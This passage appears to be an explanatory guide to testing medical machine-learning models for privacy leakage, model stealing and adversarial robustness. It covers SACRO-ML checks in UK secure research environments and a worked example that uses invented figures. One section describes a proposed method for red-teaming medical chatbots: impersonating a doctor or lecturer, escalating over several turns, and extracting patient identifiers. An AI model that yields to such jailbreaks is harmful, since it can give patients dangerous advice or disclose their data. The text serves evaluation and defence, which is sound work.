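The software's results can still be hard to interpret. In *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022), Smith, Preen and colleagues write that most such tools work only with particular types of model and require a lot of expertise. They also criticise privacy researchers for concentrating on average risk. People who check statistics before publication look at every cell of a table because a single cell can expose someone, and they need the same level of detail about a model.

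### Four privacy and copying attacks on the same models

*ML-DOCTOR* (2021) describes an early tool that Liu, Wen and colleagues built to run membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model stealing attacks together. They sorted attackers by whether the attacker could read the model's parameters and whether the attacker had some of the training data, similar data or none. They trained 20 image classifiers, using five network designs on each of four datasets, and ran the attacks on them.

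The classifiers that were more exposed to membership inference tended to be harder to steal, with a correlation of −0.821, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which helps a membership attacker but hinders someone trying to steal the model, who doesn't have the training images and so ends up with a different model.

That correlation comes from only four datasets, and much of it reflects differences between them. All 20 classifiers classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 52% to 92%, depending mostly on the dataset. Many were too overfitted for a careful developer to deploy.

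The researchers also retrained one network design with differential privacy. The table shows results for CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and STL10 (images of animals and vehicles).

| Measure | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, private | STL10, ordinary | STL10, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | 70.6% | 65.4% | 51.6% | 34.7% |
| Membership guesses that were right | 72.1% | 50.0% | 82.3% | 53.8% |
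| Reconstructed images recognised | 69.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 20.9% |
| Agreement between stolen copy and original | 80.3% | 90.3% | 66.3% | 50.1% |

On CelebA, differential privacy reduced membership inference to the level of random guessing but made the model easier to steal. On STL10, it reduced both risks, which was unexpected given the negative correlation between them, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by a third.

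ML-Doctor did not test robustness. Eniolade's later clinical audit combines attacks on accuracy with membership inference. SACRO-ML, a later toolkit by Smith and colleagues, adds a stronger membership attack and checks that start before training.

### Checks before a model leaves a secure environment

SACRO-ML comes from secure research environments, where medical models are most regularly tested for leakage. These are computer systems, common in the UK, on which approved researchers can analyse health records without taking them away. Staff check everything that leaves and can spot a table cell that describes only two patients, but they can't find a patient's details by looking through a model's millions of parameters. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that these environments had no mature process for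 checking models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

With SACRO-ML, the environment's staff set limits on risky training settings in a file that researchers can't edit. By default, for example, an endpoint of a decision tree may contain a single patient, so the tree can include a rule that fits only that person. Staff can require more patients per endpoint, and the software warns researchers who go below that minimum. It also detects when someone changes a setting without retraining the model, which would make the recorded settings wrong.

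After training, the toolkit runs attacks on the model, including LiRA and what Smith and colleagues call a worst-case attack. The worst-case attack trains a classifier on the model's answers for patients already known to be in or out of the training data. The name refers to how much the attacker knows, and the attack doesn't necessarily make the best use of that knowledge. Unlike LiRA, it doesn't compare each record with other models' scores for the same record, so LiRA may still find exposed patients that the worst-case attack misses.

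To test for attribute inference, SACRO-ML hides one detail in each record and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. It then divides the attack's success rate on training records by its success rate on other records. If the attack recovers the detail for 12% of training patients and 8% of others, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as leakage. Comparing the two groups separates leakage from patterns that hold for everyone. But with only 100 patients in each group, the difference between 12 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

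Version 1.4.3 of SACRO-ML also has quick checks of a model's structure, which staff can run before deciding whether to spend computing time on a full attack.

Environments use such results in different ways:

- **Dundee.** At HIC, a health data service, a technical expert attacks the model with full access to its parameters and writes a report. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* reserves the right to refuse release. HIC also asks about the size of the model file, which could help to reveal records hidden inside it.
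- **Eastern England.** Staff use SACRO-ML results to release a model, send it back for revision or decide that it is too risky, under the *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026).
- **UK LLC.** This environment holds data from long-running population studies. Under a policy last changed in December 2025, UK LLC lets researchers bring models in but doesn't let any model out.
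- **Finland.** Findata, the authority for secondary use of health data, has applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model. According to Brännvall and colleagues, attack testing is one question among many.

A total ban best protects the people in the data, but it also stops other hospitals from using or checking the model. More recent guidance tries to match the checks to the risk. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data could be. Some models store training records, so no attack is needed to show the privacy risk. For these, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) gives the options of anonymising the training data or letting trusted users query the model without receiving a copy.

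These checks test for disclosure but not for wrong answers caused by altered inputs. That makes sense for an organisation whose main duty is to the people in its data, but somebody else then has to test robustness, often months later. If a company takes a classifier out of the environment and trains it further to resist altered X-rays, the disclosure report no longer applies to the model the company sells.

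### A proposal for medical language models

For a chatbot, testing accuracy under attack often means testing whether someone can talk it into giving dangerous advice, which is called jailbreaking. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, December 2025) proposes a method for testing jailbreaking and privacy leakage together, but reports no results.

Testers would write prompts for different medical specialties, starting with those where bad advice could kill someone quickly, such as emergency medicine. In some prompts they would pose as a doctor or a toxicology lecturer, and in others they would build up to a harmful request over several turns. In a separate set, they would ask the model for identifying details from invented patient records, each containing a name, date of birth, medical record number and US social security number.

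Testers would score each answer from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance, and count a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. For privacy, they would count how many of the four identifiers the model revealed. Keeping these results separate is sensible because a chatbot that refuses to discuss lethal doses may still reveal a patient's name.

The first of the proposal's two weaknesses is that its privacy test uses invented records without training the model on them. Putting a record in the prompt shows whether the model will repeat text from the prompt, not whether it memorised any training data. Testers could fix this by first training a copy of the model on the invented records, as Stibbe and colleagues did with random labels.

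The suggested models, GPT-2 and a smaller version of it, are also a poor choice. They run on an ordinary computer, which keeps costs low, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak has no refusals to overcome. The results would show whether the test software works but reveal little about chatbots that hospitals might use now.

### Testing the model that doctors will use

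Developers often change a model between the laboratory and the hospital. They may compress it so that it runs faster, round its scores or shrink each X-ray before the model processes it. Any of these steps can change a test result. Suppose the upload page compresses images and erases the changes made by PGD. The classifier would look robust when tested through the page, but an attacker could still fool it with changes designed to survive image compression.

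A reviewer should test the whole system, then the model on its own in case someone obtains a copy. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model file lets the reviewer check later that the hospital installed the same file.

Patient-level membership tests are an exception because they measure the training method as well as the deployed model. The reviewer can make the results useful by copying the developers' training method exactly, including any adversarial training, and by also attacking the deployed model directly.

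### How much leakage could the test have missed?

A privacy attack may fail because it is too weak, so Brännvall and colleagues argue that reviewers should treat a privacy test like a laboratory measurement and find out what it can detect by running it on models with a known amount of leakage. For example, a reviewer could plant records in the training data of a practice model and see how many the attack finds. If it misses records that the model has clearly memorised, its failure on the real classifier is very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't leak.

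Chance also limits what a test can detect. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records, it would flag about one even if the model leaked nothing. Four or more flags would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so a reviewer might treat four as evidence of leakage. But if the model exposed exactly two patients' records, the test would reach four flags only about a quarter of the time.

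A failed privacy attack doesn't prove that there is no risk. If an attack fails on all of 300 patients chosen at random from the training set, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 1% of the patients in that set. In a training set of 10,000 patients, almost 100 could still be exposed, and a stronger attack might expose more.

### A worked assessment

Suppose the hospital asks for a review of two versions of the X-ray classifier. The developers trained version 1 normally, apart from some protection against altered images, and gave version 2 much more adversarial training. The reviewer attacks both with the same white-box methods on 1,000 new X-rays. To test whether an attacker can tell which patients were in the training data, the reviewer trains 200 models with each version's training method, each on data from a random half of 10,000 patients. To test whether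 an attacker can copy the classifier, the reviewer allows 10,000 queries. All the results in this example are invented.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy under attack | 62% | 71% |
| Average membership AUC | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Membership AUC of the most exposed patient | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Agreement between stolen copy and original | 85% | 84% |

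The gain in accuracy under attack is too large to be chance, given that each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The fall in clean accuracy is less certain. Both versions classified the same X-rays, so the reviewer can count those that only one version got right. If version 1 alone was right on 70 and version 2 alone on 50, the difference could be chance, but 25 against 5 would almost certainly reflect a real fall.

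Average membership risk hardly changes, so a reviewer who looked only at that row would see no privacy problem. The most exposed patient's result is very different. Picking the highest of 10,000 scores exaggerates this result. Even if the model exposed nobody, the highest score would be around 0.65 by chance, but both versions are well above that. The reviewer can remove the exaggeration by testing the same patients again on a fresh set of models.

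To judge how faithful the stolen copies are, the reviewer works out how often a model built without stealing anything would agree with the original. Suppose the original and a public model both answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", are each right 90% of the time, and make unrelated mistakes. They would agree on 82% of X-rays, so a stolen copy that agrees with the original on 85% is barely more faithful than the public model.

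#### If only hospital staff can use it

Many staff can already open patients' records, and the hospital can log their queries, so the increase in membership risk matters less here than elsewhere. The choice therefore depends mainly on accuracy.

If the 2-point fall in clean accuracy is real, version 2 would misread about 200 more unaltered X-rays in every 10,000. Its extra robustness helps only when someone has altered an image. If q is the share of X-rays that attackers alter, the two versions make equally many mistakes when

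$$0.90(1-q) + 0.62q = 0.88(1-q) + 0.71q$$

This makes q about 18%, so version 1 gives more correct answers unless attackers alter nearly one X-ray in five. An attacker may choose the cases where a mistake does the most harm, so the hospital might count a mistake caused by an attack as ten times worse than an ordinary one. Attackers would still have to alter about 2% of X-rays for version 2 to be the better choice.

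The hospital should keep version 1 and make it harder to alter images on their way from the scanner, for example with digital signatures. An insurer whose claimants upload their own X-rays might reasonably choose version 2.

#### If anyone can download it

For a public release, the reviewer should reject version 2. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an attacker who accepts a 0.1% false-positive rate would detect the most exposed patient in about 3% of models trained like version 1 and 28% of those trained like version 2. If, before the attack, that patient had a 1% chance of being in the training data, a positive result would be right about 22% of the time with version 1 and 74% with version 2.

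Version 1 isn't ready either. Membership would usually reveal only that someone had an X-ray at this hospital, but the hospital could never withdraw the parameters once it released them, and a score of 0.80 leaves little margin if attacks improve. Deleting the most exposed patient's records and retraining may not solve the problem. Brännvall and colleagues note that removing some records can leave others more exposed. The hospital could try differential privacy for each patient and rerun every test in the table. If that made the diagnoses too inaccurate, the hospital could let outside researchers query version 1 without giving them a copy.

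### When to test again

Retraining requires a full new assessment, but smaller changes may need only some of the tests. If the hospital shows scores to more decimal places, the reviewer should repeat the privacy and copying tests through the upload page. If it changes how images are shrunk, the reviewer should repeat the evasion test. Opening the page to other hospitals changes who can attack the model, so the reviewer has to go back to the first step. The reviewer should also test again when someone publishes a much better attack, even if the hospital has changed nothing.

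Updating a model creates a privacy risk that a test of the new version alone would miss. An attacker can submit the same X-ray before and after an update and compare the confidence scores. If confidence jumps from 70% to 95% for one patient but barely moves for similar patients, the developers may have added that patient's records to the training data between the two versions. The reviewer should therefore give the membership attack both versions' answers.

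Full patient-level tests may take too many resources to run on every small update. *Privacy vulnerabilities in machine learning* (Bai, 2026) proposes comparing models' membership risk by measuring each model's loss on training records against that of a fixed reference model. A hospital could use a measure like this to decide which updates to test fully first, but an average loss could still hide one exposed patient.

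The hospital also needs to know when a test result no longer applies. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a release certificate that records the model version, the tests, their results and an expiry date. For our classifier, it should also list the attackers the reviewer considered and the smallest leak the tests could detect. Someone who later wants to publish the parameters could then see that the reviewer had approved the model only for hospital staff.
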